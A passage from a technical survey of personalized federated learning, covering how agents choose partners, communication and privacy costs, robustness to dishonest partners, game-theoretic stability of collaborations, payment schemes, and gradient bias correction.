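It adds $j$ to the small group with probability $u/(u+v)$, and otherwise removes $j$ from the large one. If $u$ and $v$ are both 0, it adds $j$. The two groups are the same at the end, unless the search stopped early because the group was full.

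The large group lets the search find partners that are useful only together. In the first row of the table, adding the model 5 to agent 1's own model raises the loss, so $u=0$. Removing it from the full group also raises the loss, so $v=0$, and the search adds it. Adding the model −5 then lowers the loss from 9 to 0.1, and agent 1 ends up with both. In the second row, the search always keeps exactly one partner. In larger cases, it can still choose the wrong partners because it never reconsiders a decision within a round.

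Every agent also has a budget, the largest number of partners whose models it can receive in a round. Before the main training, each agent trains alone for a few passes over its data. It then searches over all the other agents, in batches that fit the budget, and keeps a fixed list of possible partners. In later rounds it receives models only from this list and repeats the search within it. This is why the number of partners in use could only fall during training.

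In the main tests, each agent had data from either three of the ten CIFAR-10 classes or an uneven mix of all ten. Accuracy is in percent.

| Method | CIFAR-10, three classes | CIFAR-10, uneven mix | FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local training | 78.3 | 80.4 | 87.3 |
| FedAvg with fine-tuning | 81.9 | 82.8 | 91.6 |
| Ditto | 81.2 | 83.1 | 90.8 |
| DPFL, no budget limit | 83.0 | 84.4 | 94.3 |
| DPFL, 10% of the agents | 82.5 | 83.9 | 94.1 |
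| DPFL, 5% of the agents | 82.2 | 82.9 | 93.8 |

Choosing partners this way raised accuracy by 2.5 to 7 points over local training, and a budget of a tenth of the agents lowered it very little. The gain over methods that simply adapt a shared model was much smaller, and with the smallest budget DPFL fell just behind Ditto on the uneven mix. Kharrat and colleagues used one fixed penalty for Ditto on all datasets, so a tuned version might have closed more of the gap. Replacing the search with random partners lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about four points. Repeating the full search over all agents in every round added at most about one point.

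### Trusting a partner on some examples only

All these methods give each partner a single weight that applies to every example. But two agents may agree about cats and disagree about dog breeds, and an agent that has seen only cars shouldn't influence how others label cats. *Whom to Trust?* (Abourayya, Kleesiek and colleagues, 2025) proposes FedMosaic, which lets trust vary from one example to the next. Agents exchange predictions on a public set of unlabelled examples, as in FedMD, and never share their models.

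For each public example, every agent sends the server its predicted label and a confidence score. The score is either how common the predicted class is in the agent's own data or a measure of how certain its model is. The server adds up the scores for each label and chooses the label with the highest total. If two agents predict "cat" with confidences of 0.3 and 0.4 and one predicts "lynx" with 0.9, the server chooses "lynx".

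Each agent then trains on its private data and on the public data with these labels. It multiplies the loss on the public data by its own weight,

$$\lambda_i=\exp\left(-\frac{L_i^{\text{pub}}-L_i^{\text{priv}}}{L_i^{\text{priv}}}\right),$$

where $L_i^{\text{pub}}$ and $L_i^{\text{priv}}$ are the losses of its current model on the public and private data. If the two losses are equal, $\lambda_i=1$. If the public loss is twice the private one, $\lambda_i$ falls to 0.37, and if it is ten times as high, to about 0.0001. An agent that disagrees strongly with the others therefore goes back to local training.

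The division of trust is only partly personalized, because the server chooses one label per example for all agents. If two agents need different labels for the same picture, at least one receives the wrong label and can only reduce $\lambda_i$ for the whole public set. The private loss in the formula is also computed on the agent's training data. An agent that has overfitted a small dataset therefore has a very low private loss, which makes $\lambda_i$ small when the agent could benefit from help.

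Abourayya and colleagues compare every method with local training and with centralized training, in which one model learns from everyone's pooled data. Many methods missed this demanding standard. In the table, "two classes" means that each of 15 agents had pictures from only two classes. In the DomainNet and Office-10 tests, the agents had different classes and different styles of picture, such as sketches or webcam images.

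| Method | CIFAR-10, two classes | CIFAR-10, uneven mix | DomainNet | Office-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralized training | 87.9 | 87.9 | 66.2 | 40.9 |
| Local training | 88.01 | 83.9 | 84.6 | 86.8 |
| Ditto | 87.9 | 83.9 | 81.5 | 80.6 |
| APFL | 88.0 | 83.8 | 80.6 | 80.9 |
| FedMosaic | 88.03 | 86.2 | 87.4 | 89.1 |

On CIFAR-10 with two classes per agent, FedMosaic beat local training by only 0.02 points, a negligible gain, and Abourayya and colleagues ask whether collaboration is justified in such a setting. With an uneven mix of classes, FedMosaic beat local training by 2.2 points but did worse than centralized training. It gained 2.8 points over local training on DomainNet and 2.3 on Office-10. On both datasets, Ditto and APFL did worse than local training.

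The public data favoured FedMosaic, because Abourayya and colleagues drew them from the same dataset as the agents' private data, with all classes equally common. When they made the public classes increasingly uneven, FedMosaic's accuracy fell, but never below that of local training.

### Communication

Testing every partner, like comparing gradients, takes a number of messages that grows with the square of the number of agents. The table gives the message counts for 100 agents that all choose their own partners.

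| Method | What agents test | Data used for the test | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedFomo | Models | Validation set | Up to 9,900 models per round |
| FedeRiCo | Models | Training data | 300 models and 300 gradients per round |
| *Your Data, My Model* | Gradient steps | All of the agent's data | 2,000 gradients per step |
| *SP-CACW* | Running averages of gradients | Training data | 9,900 gradients per step |
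| DPFL, 10 partners | Groups of models | Validation set | 19,800 models at the start, then 1,000 per round |
| FedMosaic | Shared labels | Training data | 100 lists of labels per round |

The savings come from testing fewer partners, so an agent can miss useful ones. FedeRiCo keeps the old scores of agents it hasn't tested lately, and these go out of date. In SP-CACW, agent 0 can stop asking for gradients from agents with zero weight, but its estimates of their bias then stop improving, so it won't notice if one of them becomes useful. FedMosaic avoids the problem because its messages are small. For 10,000 public images and ten classes, each agent uploads about 15 kilobytes, compared with 2.6 megabytes for the parameters of the small network in Abourayya and colleagues' example.

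### Worn-out validation data

Each test reuses the same few examples. In DPFL's CIFAR-10 experiments, an agent had about 500 images and kept about 100 of them for validation. It used the validation images to choose among 99 possible partners at the start, to choose again in each of almost 100 rounds, and finally to pick the best of its models.

With so few examples, a useless partner can look good by chance. Suppose an agent tests 20 models that are exactly as accurate as its own, and each differs from the agent's model in whether it is right on 10 of the 100 validation pictures. Each measured difference in accuracy has a standard error of about three points. If the tests were independent, the best of the 20 would appear about six points better than the agent's own model, which is more than most of the gains in these experiments. The impossibility theorems for agents with unknown partners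 rest on the same effect, with so many candidates that the agent can't tell the good ones from the lucky ones.

Larger validation sets reduce the risk but leave less data for training, and an agent that needs partners usually has little data to begin with. Kharrat and colleagues held out the same share of the data for every method, so that each could keep its best model. A clinic that trains alone could decide beforehand how long to train and then train on most of the held-out examples too, which would make local training a stronger baseline than the one in the table.

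### What partners learn about each other's data

To choose partners individually, an agent must score each one's contribution, so it can't use secure aggregation, which reveals only the sum.

An agent that tests others by their gradients can learn a lot about their data, because it chooses the model at which they compute those gradients. In the linear regression that Abdurakhmanova and colleagues study, agent $j$'s gradient at the model $x$ is $\tfrac{2}{m}(A^\top A\,x-A^\top y)$, where the rows of $A$ are its $m$ examples and $y$ holds their labels. This is a linear function of $x$ plus a constant, so with 20 parameters, exact gradients at 21 suitably chosen models are enough to solve for $A^\top A$ and $A^\top y$. If agent $j$ has one example, these determine it up to its sign. If it has ten, they reveal which combinations of features occur together, though not the individual records. Abdurakhmanova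 and colleagues call their method privacy-preserving because the raw data stay where they are, but this protects less than the term suggests. Adding noise to the gradients would help, but it would also make the rewards less reliable.

Predictions reveal less than gradients, but they still reveal something. When FedMosaic's confidence scores are class frequencies, they show how common each class is in an agent's data, and a hospital's classes may be diagnoses. Abourayya and colleagues propose adding random noise to protect the scores. By their formula, a privacy budget of 1 per round with 3,000 public images and a failure probability of $10^{-5}$ requires noise with a standard deviation of about 265, on scores that lie between 0 and 1. With 15 agents, that would make the weighted vote almost random. The agents could leave out the scores and count all votes equally, but an older method that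 does this and also lacks the personal weight $\lambda_i$ reached only 73.9% on CIFAR-10 with two classes per agent.

### Dishonest partners

Testing offers some protection against partners that send bad models, by accident or on purpose. Kharrat and colleagues swapped the labels of 40 out of 100 agents in the same way. At first, many of the other 60 chose partners with swapped labels, since models that have barely begun training are hard to tell apart. If the 40 trained alone and kept sending their models, the 60 eventually stopped choosing them. If the 40 also chose partners, their models moved closer to those of the 60, and at the end less than a tenth of the 60's links still led to them. The 40 were not set up to deceive the others, and Kharrat and colleagues say that resistance to attacks was outside the scope of their work.

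A deliberate attacker could pass the test by sending a model that works well on ordinary pictures but gives a wrong answer whenever a certain small mark appears in the corner. A validation set without the mark would not reveal this.

It also matters whether an agent tests what it receives before using it. In DPFL an agent tests the models it has just received before averaging them. SP-CACW combines the current step's gradients using weights from earlier steps, so a partner could behave well until it has a large weight and then send a harmful gradient, which agent 0 would apply before noticing. Kiselman and Levy capped the length of gradients in their experiments, which limits the damage from a single step, but they leave protection against malicious agents to future work.

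## Can an agent benefit from one that gains nothing in return?

An agent that tests its partners learns which ones help it, but not whether it helps them, and often it doesn't. Help can be one-sided because one agent has far more data, is harmed more by a wrong model, or is closer to its optimum.

### Three one-sided pairs

Suppose a clinic has 10 patients and a hospital has 1,000. Each patient's recovery time has variance 1, and the two true means are 0.3 apart. By the formula for mixing two averages, the clinic should put a weight of 0.52 on the hospital's average, which cuts its mean squared error by 52%. The hospital should put a weight of 0.005 on the clinic's average, which cuts its error by 0.5%. The gap between the means is the same for both, but the clinic's own average has 100 times the variance of the hospital's.

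The hospital also has more to lose. If both used the midpoint of the two averages, each would have an error of 0.048, which is close to the best the clinic can do but 48 times the hospital's error when it works alone. If the hospital gives the clinic's average a weight above about 1%, it does worse than it would with local training.

The benefit can also be one-sided because the agents' losses differ. Suppose a children's hospital and a general hospital each choose a drug dose, and their best doses $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 0.5 apart. Hospital $i$ has the loss $f_i(x)=\tfrac12a_i(x-x_i)^2$, where $a_i$ measures how harmful a wrong dose is, with $a_1=10$ for the children's hospital and $a_2=1$ for the general hospital. Adopting the general hospital's dose would give the children's hospital an extra loss of $\tfrac12\cdot10\cdot0.5^2=1.25$, while the reverse would give the general hospital an extra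 loss of only 0.125. So if each can accept an extra loss of 0.5, the general hospital can use the children's hospital's dose, but the children's hospital can't use the general hospital's, however much data either has.

The similarity ratio of Philippenko and colleagues is one-sided for another reason. Each agent's ratio compares the squared distance between its gradient and the other agent's with the squared length of its own. Suppose that at some model, A's gradient has length 10, B's has length 5, and both point the same way. The squared distance is 25, so A's ratio for B is $1-25/100=0.75$ and A uses B's gradient, but B's ratio for A is $1-25/25=0$, so B ignores A's.

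Suppose both losses have curvature 1, and A's optimum is 10 units away while B's is 5 units away in the same direction. With a step size of 1, B's gradient would take A halfway to its optimum, but A's gradient would take B 5 units past its own, leaving B's loss unchanged. Which agent benefits depends on where the model is. If training had started 5 units beyond A's optimum, B would have been farther from its optimum than A, and B would have used A's gradient instead.

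### What a directed graph allows

In a directed collaboration graph, the general hospital can use the children's hospital's gradients while the children's hospital uses only its own. An undirected graph doesn't allow this, because two agents either use each other's models or don't exchange anything.

The all-for-all algorithm of Even and colleagues doesn't allow this, because its weight matrix $W=\Lambda\Lambda^\top$ is symmetric. Suppose the general hospital's filter gives both hospitals a weight of ½ and the children's hospital's filter accepts only itself. Then

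$$\Lambda=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\ \tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix},\qquad W=\begin{pmatrix}1&\tfrac12\\ \tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix},$$

and the children's hospital, in the first row, uses the general hospital's gradients with a weight of ½ although its filter rejected them. Each model still settles at its own optimum, so there is no lasting bias. But if the two hospitals' gradients are equally noisy, every step of the children's hospital has 25% more variance than a step on its own gradient.

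The directed graph in DPFL avoids this because each agent picks its own partners. *Decentralized Directed Collaboration for Personalized Federated Learning* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) presents DFedPGP, a method that uses a directed graph for a practical reason. Its agents send models directly to one another, without a server. If every exchange had to go both ways, an agent might wait for a neighbour that has gone offline, and the whole network could stall.

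As in FedRep, agents share the lower layers of their networks and keep the last layer private. In each round, an agent

1. trains its last layer for one pass over its data, with the shared layers fixed;
2. trains the shared layers for five passes, with the last layer fixed;
3. splits its shared layers into equal shares, keeps one and sends the others to randomly chosen agents;
4. adds up the shares that it has received.

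In step 4, the shares that an agent receives don't generally add up to one whole model. Suppose three agents hold the numbers 0, 6 and 12. Agent 1 sends to agent 2, agent 2 sends to both of the others, and agent 3 sends to agent 1. If they repeat the exchange, their numbers settle at 8, 6 and 4 instead of all reaching the average, 6, because agent 1 receives larger shares in total than it gives away and agent 3 receives smaller ones.

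Push-sum fixes this by having every agent keep a second number, which starts at 1, and split and send it in the same way as the first. The second numbers settle at 4/3, 1 and 2/3. Each agent then divides its first number by its second, and all three get 6.

In the long run, then, every agent contributes equally to the shared layers, whatever the direction of the links. The convergence proof also requires that, within some fixed number of rounds, messages can travel from every agent to every other, directly or through other agents. A hospital that always sends and never receives would break that condition. DFedPGP therefore allows one-way help in a single round but not permanently.

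Liu and colleagues tested it with 100 agents, each exchanging models with ten others per round. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent for agents with an uneven mix of all ten classes and for agents with two classes each. Local training reached 63.2% in the first setting and 85.2% in the second.

| What agents send | Graph | Uneven mix | Two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | Undirected | 82.5 | 90.2 |
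| Whole model | Directed | 83.1 | 90.7 |
| All but the last layer | Undirected | 84.7 | 90.9 |
| All but the last layer | Directed (DFedPGP) | 85.6 | 91.3 |

The directed graph added 0.4 to 0.9 points, and the private last layer added 0.5 to 2.5. Liu and colleagues think directed links help because an agent can receive from some agents and send to others, so it is in contact with more of the network in each round. If so, the gain doesn't come from matching agents with the partners that help them most. Liu and colleagues leave the choice of partners to future work.

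### Which groups hold together

The hospital that cuts its error by 0.5% has little reason to help the clinic, since helping takes computing time and may reveal something about its patients. *Model-sharing Games* (Donahue and Kleinberg, 2020) uses game theory to work out which groups of agents would form if each cared only about its own error.

Agent $j$ has $n_j$ samples. The noise in a sample has variance $\mu_e$ on average, and the agents' true means scatter with variance $\sigma^2$. Agents divide into groups, and each group averages its members' estimates in proportion to their samples. If a group has $N$ samples in all, agent $j$'s expected squared error is

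$$\frac{\mu_e}{N}+\sigma^2\,\frac{\sum_{i\ne j}n_i^2+(N-n_j)^2}{N^2}.$$

The first term is variance and the second is bias. A division into groups is *core-stable* if no set of agents could leave and form a new group in which all of them would be better off.

If every agent has $n$ samples, the error in a group of $M$ simplifies to $\sigma^2+(\mu_e/n-\sigma^2)/M$. A larger group has lower error when $n<\mu_e/\sigma^2$ and higher error when $n>\mu_e/\sigma^2$, so either everyone joins one group or everyone works alone. The table shows a case with unequal sample sizes, where $\mu_e=10$, $\sigma^2=1$, agents a and b have 5 samples each, and agent c has 25.

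| Groups | Error of a | Error of b | Error of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| All alone | 2 | 2 | 0.40 |
| a with b, c alone | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.40 |
| b with c, a alone | 2 | 1.72 | 0.39 |
| All together | 1.55 | 1.55 | 0.41 |

Agent c would like to join one small agent, but not both. Agent b would rather join a than c, because c would supply five sixths of the data in a group with b, and the shared model would be close to c's mean. Only the grouping in the second row is stable, so the small agents turn the large one down. They wouldn't have to if each could choose how much of c's estimate to use.

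Donahue and Kleinberg also analysed that case. If three agents have 30 samples each and a fourth has 300, every agent has more than $\mu_e/\sigma^2=10$ samples, so none would join a group that trains one common model. In the next table, the agents can personalize, either by mixing their own estimate with the group's average or by choosing a separate weight for each of the other agents.

| Arrangement | Error of a small agent | Error of the large agent |
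|---|---|---|
| All alone | 0.333 | 0.0333 |
| Small agents together, own estimate mixed with the average | 0.278 | 0.0333 |
| All together, own estimate mixed with the average | 0.280 | 0.0326 |
| All together, a separate weight for every agent | 0.269 | 0.0325 |

When agents can only mix in the group average, no single agent gains by leaving the full group, but the three small ones would gain by leaving together. When each agent can set a separate weight for every other agent, all of them do best in the full group, because an agent can give any newcomer a weight of zero and so is never made worse off by another member.

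This result removes the conflict over model quality, but it assumes that agents know $\mu_e$ and $\sigma^2$, which they need to set the weights, and that helping others has no drawbacks. The large agent's error falls by about 2%, so even a small drawback could make it unwilling to help.

Self-interest can also raise the total error of all agents. The follow-up paper, *Optimality and Stability in Federated Learning* (2021), gives the first upper limit on this effect, comparing the total error of the worst stable division with that of the best possible one. In the example with 5, 5 and 25 samples, the stable division is also the best possible one. Its total error, with each agent's error weighted by its number of samples, is 25, compared with 25.7 when all agents train together and 30 when each trains alone.

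### When agents choose how much data to contribute

An agent may also stay in the group but contribute fewer samples. *One for One, or All for All* (Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2021) gives every agent an accuracy target and assumes that it wants to reach that target with as few samples as possible. In a *stable equilibrium*, no agent can cut its own contribution and still meet its target. In an *envy-free equilibrium*, no agent could swap contributions with an agent that contributes less and still meet its target.

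If all agents contribute equally, nobody envies anyone, so an envy-free solution always exists, but a stable one may not. In one example, three agents are arranged in a ring, and each needs one sample, either its own or one from the agent before it. If agents 1 and 2 both collect a sample, all three have what they need, but agent 2 can rely on agent 1's sample, so it stops collecting. Agent 3 then has to collect its own sample, which lets agent 1 stop, and the cycle repeats without end.

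Part of the problem is that agents can collect only whole samples. Blum and colleagues proved that a stable equilibrium exists if contributions can vary continuously, an agent's own data help it at no less than some minimum rate, and other agents' data help it at no more than some fixed rate. Each agent's smallest sufficient contribution then changes smoothly with what the others do, and a standard fixed-point theorem gives a set of contributions in which no agent wants to change its own.

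An equilibrium can still be wasteful. In a simplified version of their example, 100 specialist clinics have nothing in common with one another, while a general hospital sees a few patients of every kind. A unit of an agent's own data is worth 1 to that agent. A unit of the hospital's data is worth 0.1 to each clinic, and a unit of any clinic's data is worth 0.1 to the hospital. Each agent needs data worth a total of 1.

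The solution that requires the least data is for the hospital to collect 10 units and the clinics none. But the hospital itself needs only 1, so it would collect less. The clinics would then have to collect data themselves, and once they do, the hospital can rely entirely on theirs. In the only stable equilibrium, the hospital collects nothing and every clinic collects 1 unit, for a total of 100 units instead of 10. With $k$ agents, the ratio between these totals can grow in proportion to $\sqrt k$.

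The gap disappears when agents depend mainly on their own data. For payoffs that add up as in this example, Blum and colleagues showed that if every agent contributes something in the best stable equilibrium, that equilibrium meets all the targets with the fewest samples possible. All agents are sure to contribute if, for each of them, one sample of its own is worth more than one sample from each of the others combined.

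*Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) proved that the gap has no upper limit even for two agents, because it also grows as agents demand a lower error. In its example, the best equilibrium uses $\big(\log\tfrac1\varepsilon+\log\tfrac1\delta\big)/\log\tfrac1\delta$ times as many samples as necessary, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error and $\delta$ is the permitted probability of exceeding that error. For $\delta=5\%$, the factor is 2.5 when $\varepsilon=1\%$ and about 4 when $\varepsilon=0.01\%$.

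Blum and colleagues also measured the incentive to contribute less. Four agents each had 1,600 training images of handwritten letters and a target of 70% accuracy, and two of them had harder images than the others. In 100 runs of FedAvg with full contributions, all four reached the target within ten passes over the data. If one randomly chosen agent used only a quarter of its images, it still had a 94% chance of reaching the target. Training alone, no agent reached it with half of its images or fewer.

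A different training rule lowered that chance to 45%. It tests the shared model on every agent's held-out data and draws more samples from agents still below their target. It therefore takes fewer samples from an agent that has reached its target, so that agent gains less by holding back.

### Benefit graphs

Exclusion is another way to discourage free-riding. In *Collaboration Equilibrium in Federated Learning*, Cui, Liang and colleagues (2021) studied agents that form groups and help only fellow members. For each agent, they look for the smallest set of partners that gives it its best possible model, then draw an arrow from each of those partners to the agent to form the *benefit graph*.

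An agent can belong to a group even if it gets nothing from the members it helps. Suppose agent 1 benefits only from agent 2, agent 2 only from agent 3, and agent 3 only from agent 1. If one leaves, the agent that relied on it leaves too, and all three end up alone, so they stay. Blum and colleagues' ring of three never reaches a stable arrangement because an agent there can stop contributing and still use the others' data.

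Cui and colleagues find the groups in steps.

1. Compute the benefit graph.
2. Find the sets of agents in which arrows lead from every member to every other, directly or through further members.
3. If all members of such a set already have everything they need within it, make the set a group and remove it.
4. Recompute the benefit graph for the remaining agents and repeat.

Cui and colleagues proved that every pass finds at least one group. No set of agents can then form a different group that is better for all of them.

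Collaboration collapses when benefits flow only one way along a chain of agents. Suppose all agents' data come from one distribution, and each agent's dataset contains the dataset of the agent before it. The agent with the most data learns nothing from the others, so it leaves. The agent with the second most then has nobody to learn from and leaves too, and so on until every agent trains alone.

In an experiment with US census data, two agents predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. One agent had data on about 500 people with PhDs and the other on more than 30,000 people without. Collaboration raised the PhD agent's accuracy from 66.9% to 77.0% but lowered the other's from 83.5% to 82.8%, so in equilibrium they don't collaborate.

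Another experiment used intensive-care records from ten hospitals, five with about 1,000 patients and five with about 100. The models predicted which patients would die in hospital. The score is the AUC, the probability in percent that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. "Free choice" means every hospital could use any partner it liked.

| | Alone | Free choice | Equilibrium |
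|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the ten hospitals | 66.4 | 75.9 | 70.1 |
| A small hospital in a group of seven | 59.7 | 82.5 | 64.9 |
| A tiny clinic that nobody needs | 70.0 | 83.3 | 70.0 |

In equilibrium, two of the large hospitals paired up, seven hospitals formed a group and the clinic was left alone. These groups preserved less than 40% of the average gain from free choice. The figures are rough, because more than 90% of the patients survived and a hospital with 100 patients had fewer than ten deaths. Both of the paired hospitals scored higher in equilibrium than under free choice, which would be impossible if the method always found each hospital's best partners.

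To compute the benefit graph, Cui and colleagues train a network that produces a model for any weighting of the agents' losses. Each agent searches for the weighting whose model performs best on its validation data, and the agents with nonzero weights are its partners. All agents must therefore train together once to find out which of them should collaborate. Cui and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party, such as an industry association, should run this first round.

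### Free riders and competitors

Companies may have a stronger reason to withhold help, because a better model for a rival can cost them customers. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Free-Rider and Conflict Aware Collaboration Formation for Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, consider agents that are both selfish and partly in competition. Their method, FedEgoists, follows two rules:

- an agent receives help only if it helps some other agent;
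- no agent's help may reach a competitor, directly or through others.

The second rule applies to whole paths because information passes from one model to the next. Suppose banks A and B compete, and each exchanges models with the insurer C. A's data improve C's model, which in turn improves B's, so A indirectly helps its rival. C can therefore work with only one of the two banks.

FedEgoists takes a directed benefit graph and an undirected competition graph. It first sorts the agents into sets without competitors. Within each set, it looks for groups in which help can flow from every member to every other, as Cui and colleagues do. Then it merges groups whenever the total benefit rises, the merged group contains no competitors, and help can still flow from every member to every other.

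Chen, Wu and colleagues prove that no groups in the result could gain by merging, but a different division might still be much better. If A and C are worth 1 to each other, and B and C are worth 3 to each other, the groups {A, C} and {B} satisfy the theorem because A and B compete and so can't be in the same group. But {B, C} and {A} would give three times the total benefit.

The method also assumes that an agent's benefit is the sum of what each partner adds, so a larger group never hurts a member. Kharrat and colleagues contradict this with a three-agent experiment in which two partners were harmful separately but useful together. The server must also know which companies compete, and the researchers expect companies to report this confidentially because each wants the server's protection.

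### Paying for help

If the clinic gains far more than the hospital loses by helping, the clinic could pay the hospital. In *You Get What You Give*, Murhekar, Song and colleagues (2025) designed payments among the agents that add up to zero and give each agent a payoff equal to its *Shapley value*. Agent $i$'s Shapley value is the average rise in total payoff when its data arrive, taken over all possible orders in which the agents could join one at a time.

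*Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design* (Alkarmi, Chen and Liu, 2026) shows that this approach can leave an agent worse off than local training, even though it seems fair. The paper compares it with *externality payments*, an older idea from the economics of public goods. With these payments, an agent gets back the cost of the data it contributes, then pays for all the data it uses, including its own, at a price equal to what one more unit would be worth to it.

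A one-way example in their model shows the difference. A clinic can use both its own data and a hospital's, while the hospital can use only its own. A model trained on $d$ units of usable data is worth $100\,(1-\tfrac1{1+d})$. Collecting a unit costs the clinic 4 and the hospital 10.25. The table shows how much data each collects when it acts in its own interest, and what it has left after costs and payments.

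| Arrangement | Clinic's data | Hospital's data | Left for the clinic | Left for the hospital | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each trains alone | 4.0 | 2.1 | 64.0 | 46.2 | 110.2 |
| Sharing without payments | 1.9 | 2.1 | 72.5 | 46.2 | 118.7 |
| Externality payments | 1.0 | 3.0 | 64.0 | 56.3 | 120.3 |
| Shapley payments | 3.1 | 3.0 | 30.8 | 87.0 | 117.8 |

Without payments, the hospital ignores what its data are worth to the clinic and collects as much as it would alone. Externality payments make it collect the amount that maximizes their combined payoff. The clinic is then exactly as well off as it would be alone, because its data help nobody else.

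Shapley payments leave the clinic with less than half of what it would have alone, so it would refuse to take part. The payments average over the two orders in which the data could arrive. When the hospital's data arrive first, the clinic's data add little, so the hospital gets credit for much of what the clinic could have learned from its own data. The clinic also collects three times as much data as would be best for the pair, because its reward includes the order in which its data arrive first and look most valuable.

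Alkarmi and colleagues proved both effects in general. When all agents contribute some but not all of their data, Shapley payments never produce the highest total. Externality payments do, and they leave no agent worse off than it would be alone, as long as no agent's data harm another's model. The proof applies only when at least three agents benefit from each agent's data, so the table illustrates only the amounts.

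Externality payments are less fair than Shapley payments when fairness is measured by Shapley values. In a simulation with three agents of unequal usefulness, externality payments gave the agents payoffs before costs of 0.80, 0.99 and 1.39 times their Shapley values. In a test with three agents holding 400 MNIST images each, all three stayed in the collaboration under both schemes when data cost little. At ten times that cost, under Shapley payments, some agents would have done better by leaving.

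If an agent's data harm the others on balance, externality payments charge it for the harm, so it does better alone, which also benefits the others. Shapley payments, however, can give a mildly harmful agent a reason to stay if the others' data also harm it, because they compensate it for that harm.

Payments also help when each agent alone knows the quality of its own data. *Unravelling in Collaborative Learning*, presented at NeurIPS 2024, proves that collaboration can then collapse, as it does with nested datasets, until in equilibrium either nobody collaborates or only the agent with the worst data is willing to. It also shows that payments based on each agent's effect on the others restore full collaboration. If payments are impossible, statistical checks of agents' data quality make full collaboration one of the possible equilibria with high probability.

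Agents can be rewarded with better models as well as money. *Aequa* (Tastan et al., 2025) gives agents models of different widths, so one that contributes more gets a larger and better network. *CYCle* (Tastan, Horváth and Nandakumar, 2025) chooses collaborators so that every participant has a positive and fair gain, without a server. *Incentivizing Black-Box Model Sharing with Fair Rewards and Payoffs* (Hu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes rewards and payments for agents that share only their models' predictions.

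### Do agents have to be selfish?

Everything here about stable groups and payments assumes that an agent helps only if it gains. That assumption is mostly irrelevant to phones, because the company that runs the training owns the resulting model, as Chen, Wu and colleagues note, and phones don't negotiate with each other.

The assumption that organisations won't help others without gaining something in return is stronger than it looks when each agent keeps a personalized model. In the census example, the agent with 30,000 people loses accuracy only if it uses the collaboration's model. It could keep its own model, which is 83.5% accurate, and still let the PhD agent learn from it. It would still have to compute and send updates, and it would risk its privacy or its position in the market. These burdens are high for some agents, but an agent for which they are low might well help even if it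 gains nothing.

Donahue and Kleinberg say they describe how self-interested agents would behave without judging whether that is good. Society might prefer that many agents take part, or that all have similar error rates, and might require them to collaborate even when it doesn't lower their own error. *Asymmetrical Reciprocity-based Federated Learning for Resolving Disparities in Medical Diagnosis* (2024) builds unequal exchange into its design to reduce inequalities in healthcare. A health service that ran all ten hospitals in Cui and colleagues' experiment would have reason to do the same, because its tiny clinic would have an AUC of 83 instead of 70, and the hospitals that helped it could keep their existing models.

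## Can dissimilar agents help without biasing the result?

When a helper's objective differs from agent 0's, agent 0 usually gives the helper less weight or drops it. But if the difference between their gradients were known, agent 0 could subtract it and keep the helper, however far apart their optima are.

### Subtracting the helpers' bias

Chayti and colleagues added this step to weighted gradient averaging. As before, $N$ helpers compute stochastic gradients at agent 0's model $x_t$, and agent 0 averages them into $\bar g_t$. Agent 0 also keeps a running estimate $c_t$ of the helpers' bias and subtracts it before using their gradients:

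$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\eta\Big[(1-a)\,g_0(x_t)+a\,(\bar g_t-c_t)\Big].$$

It then updates the estimate with the same kind of running average as SP-CACW, but for all the helpers together:

$$c_{t+1}=(1-\beta)\,c_t+\beta\,\big(\bar g_t-g_0(x_t)\big).$$

For the agents with $f_A(x)=x^2$ and $f_B(x)=(x-10)^2$, B's gradient is $2x-20$, always 20 lower than A's. Once A has learned this difference, $c=-20$, subtracting it from B's gradient gives $2x$, which equals A's gradient. With a weight of 0.1 on B, A's model then settles at 0 instead of 1, and B is as useful to A as a copy of A.

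If an outside source supplied an estimate of the bias, with noise of variance $v^2/N$ that is independent of the gradients, the agents would get a linear speedup for any bias. With ten helpers, all as noisy as agent 0, and $v^2=\sigma_0^2$, the best weight on the helpers is 10/12, which reduces the noise variance in each step to a sixth of agent 0's own. If the bias were known exactly, the best weight would reduce it to an eleventh.

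No such source exists, so agent 0 has to estimate the bias from the differences $\bar g_t-g_0(x_t)$. Each difference contains agent 0's own gradient noise, which doesn't shrink when more helpers join, so Zhang and Azizan consider the assumed source unrealistic. The running estimate reduces this noise by averaging over about $1/\beta$ past steps.

### How far curvatures may differ

Past differences predict the current bias well only if the bias stays roughly constant as the model moves. It does in the example because both losses have the same curvature. If B's loss were $2(x-10)^2$, its gradient would be $4x-40$, and the difference from A's would be $2x-40$, which changes by 2 for every unit the model moves.

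Let $h$ be the largest difference between a helper's matrix of second derivatives and agent 0's. Over a distance $r$, the bias changes by at most $hr$. A smaller $\beta$ makes the estimate of the bias less noisy but more out of date, which adds more error when $h$ is large. Chayti and colleagues proved a linear speedup for general non-convex losses if $h^2$ shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt T$ as the number of steps $T$ grows. If the other constants are about 1, $h$ has to be well below 0.1 for 10,000 steps and well below 0.03 for a million. The optima can be far apart, but agent 0 needs helpers with similar curvature, and the method doesn't provide a way to find them.

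The condition becomes stricter as the federation grows. For equally noisy agents and a fixed step size, the largest $h^2$ allowed by Chayti and colleagues' bound is roughly inversely proportional to the cube of the number of agents. In their one-parameter simulation with a large curvature difference ($h=1$) and fixed $\eta$ and $\beta$, going from one helper to ten lowered the final loss substantially, but adding more made almost no difference. They attribute this plateau to the large $h$ and to not adjusting $\beta$ to the number of helpers.

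In the same kind of simulation, with a gradient noise of 10 and a bias of 4, the loss rose at first, while the bias estimate was still poor. It then fell below those of local training and weighted gradient averaging, although Chayti and colleagues had tuned the step sizes only for those two methods. A larger bias delayed convergence but did not raise the final loss.

### When the correction cancels the helper

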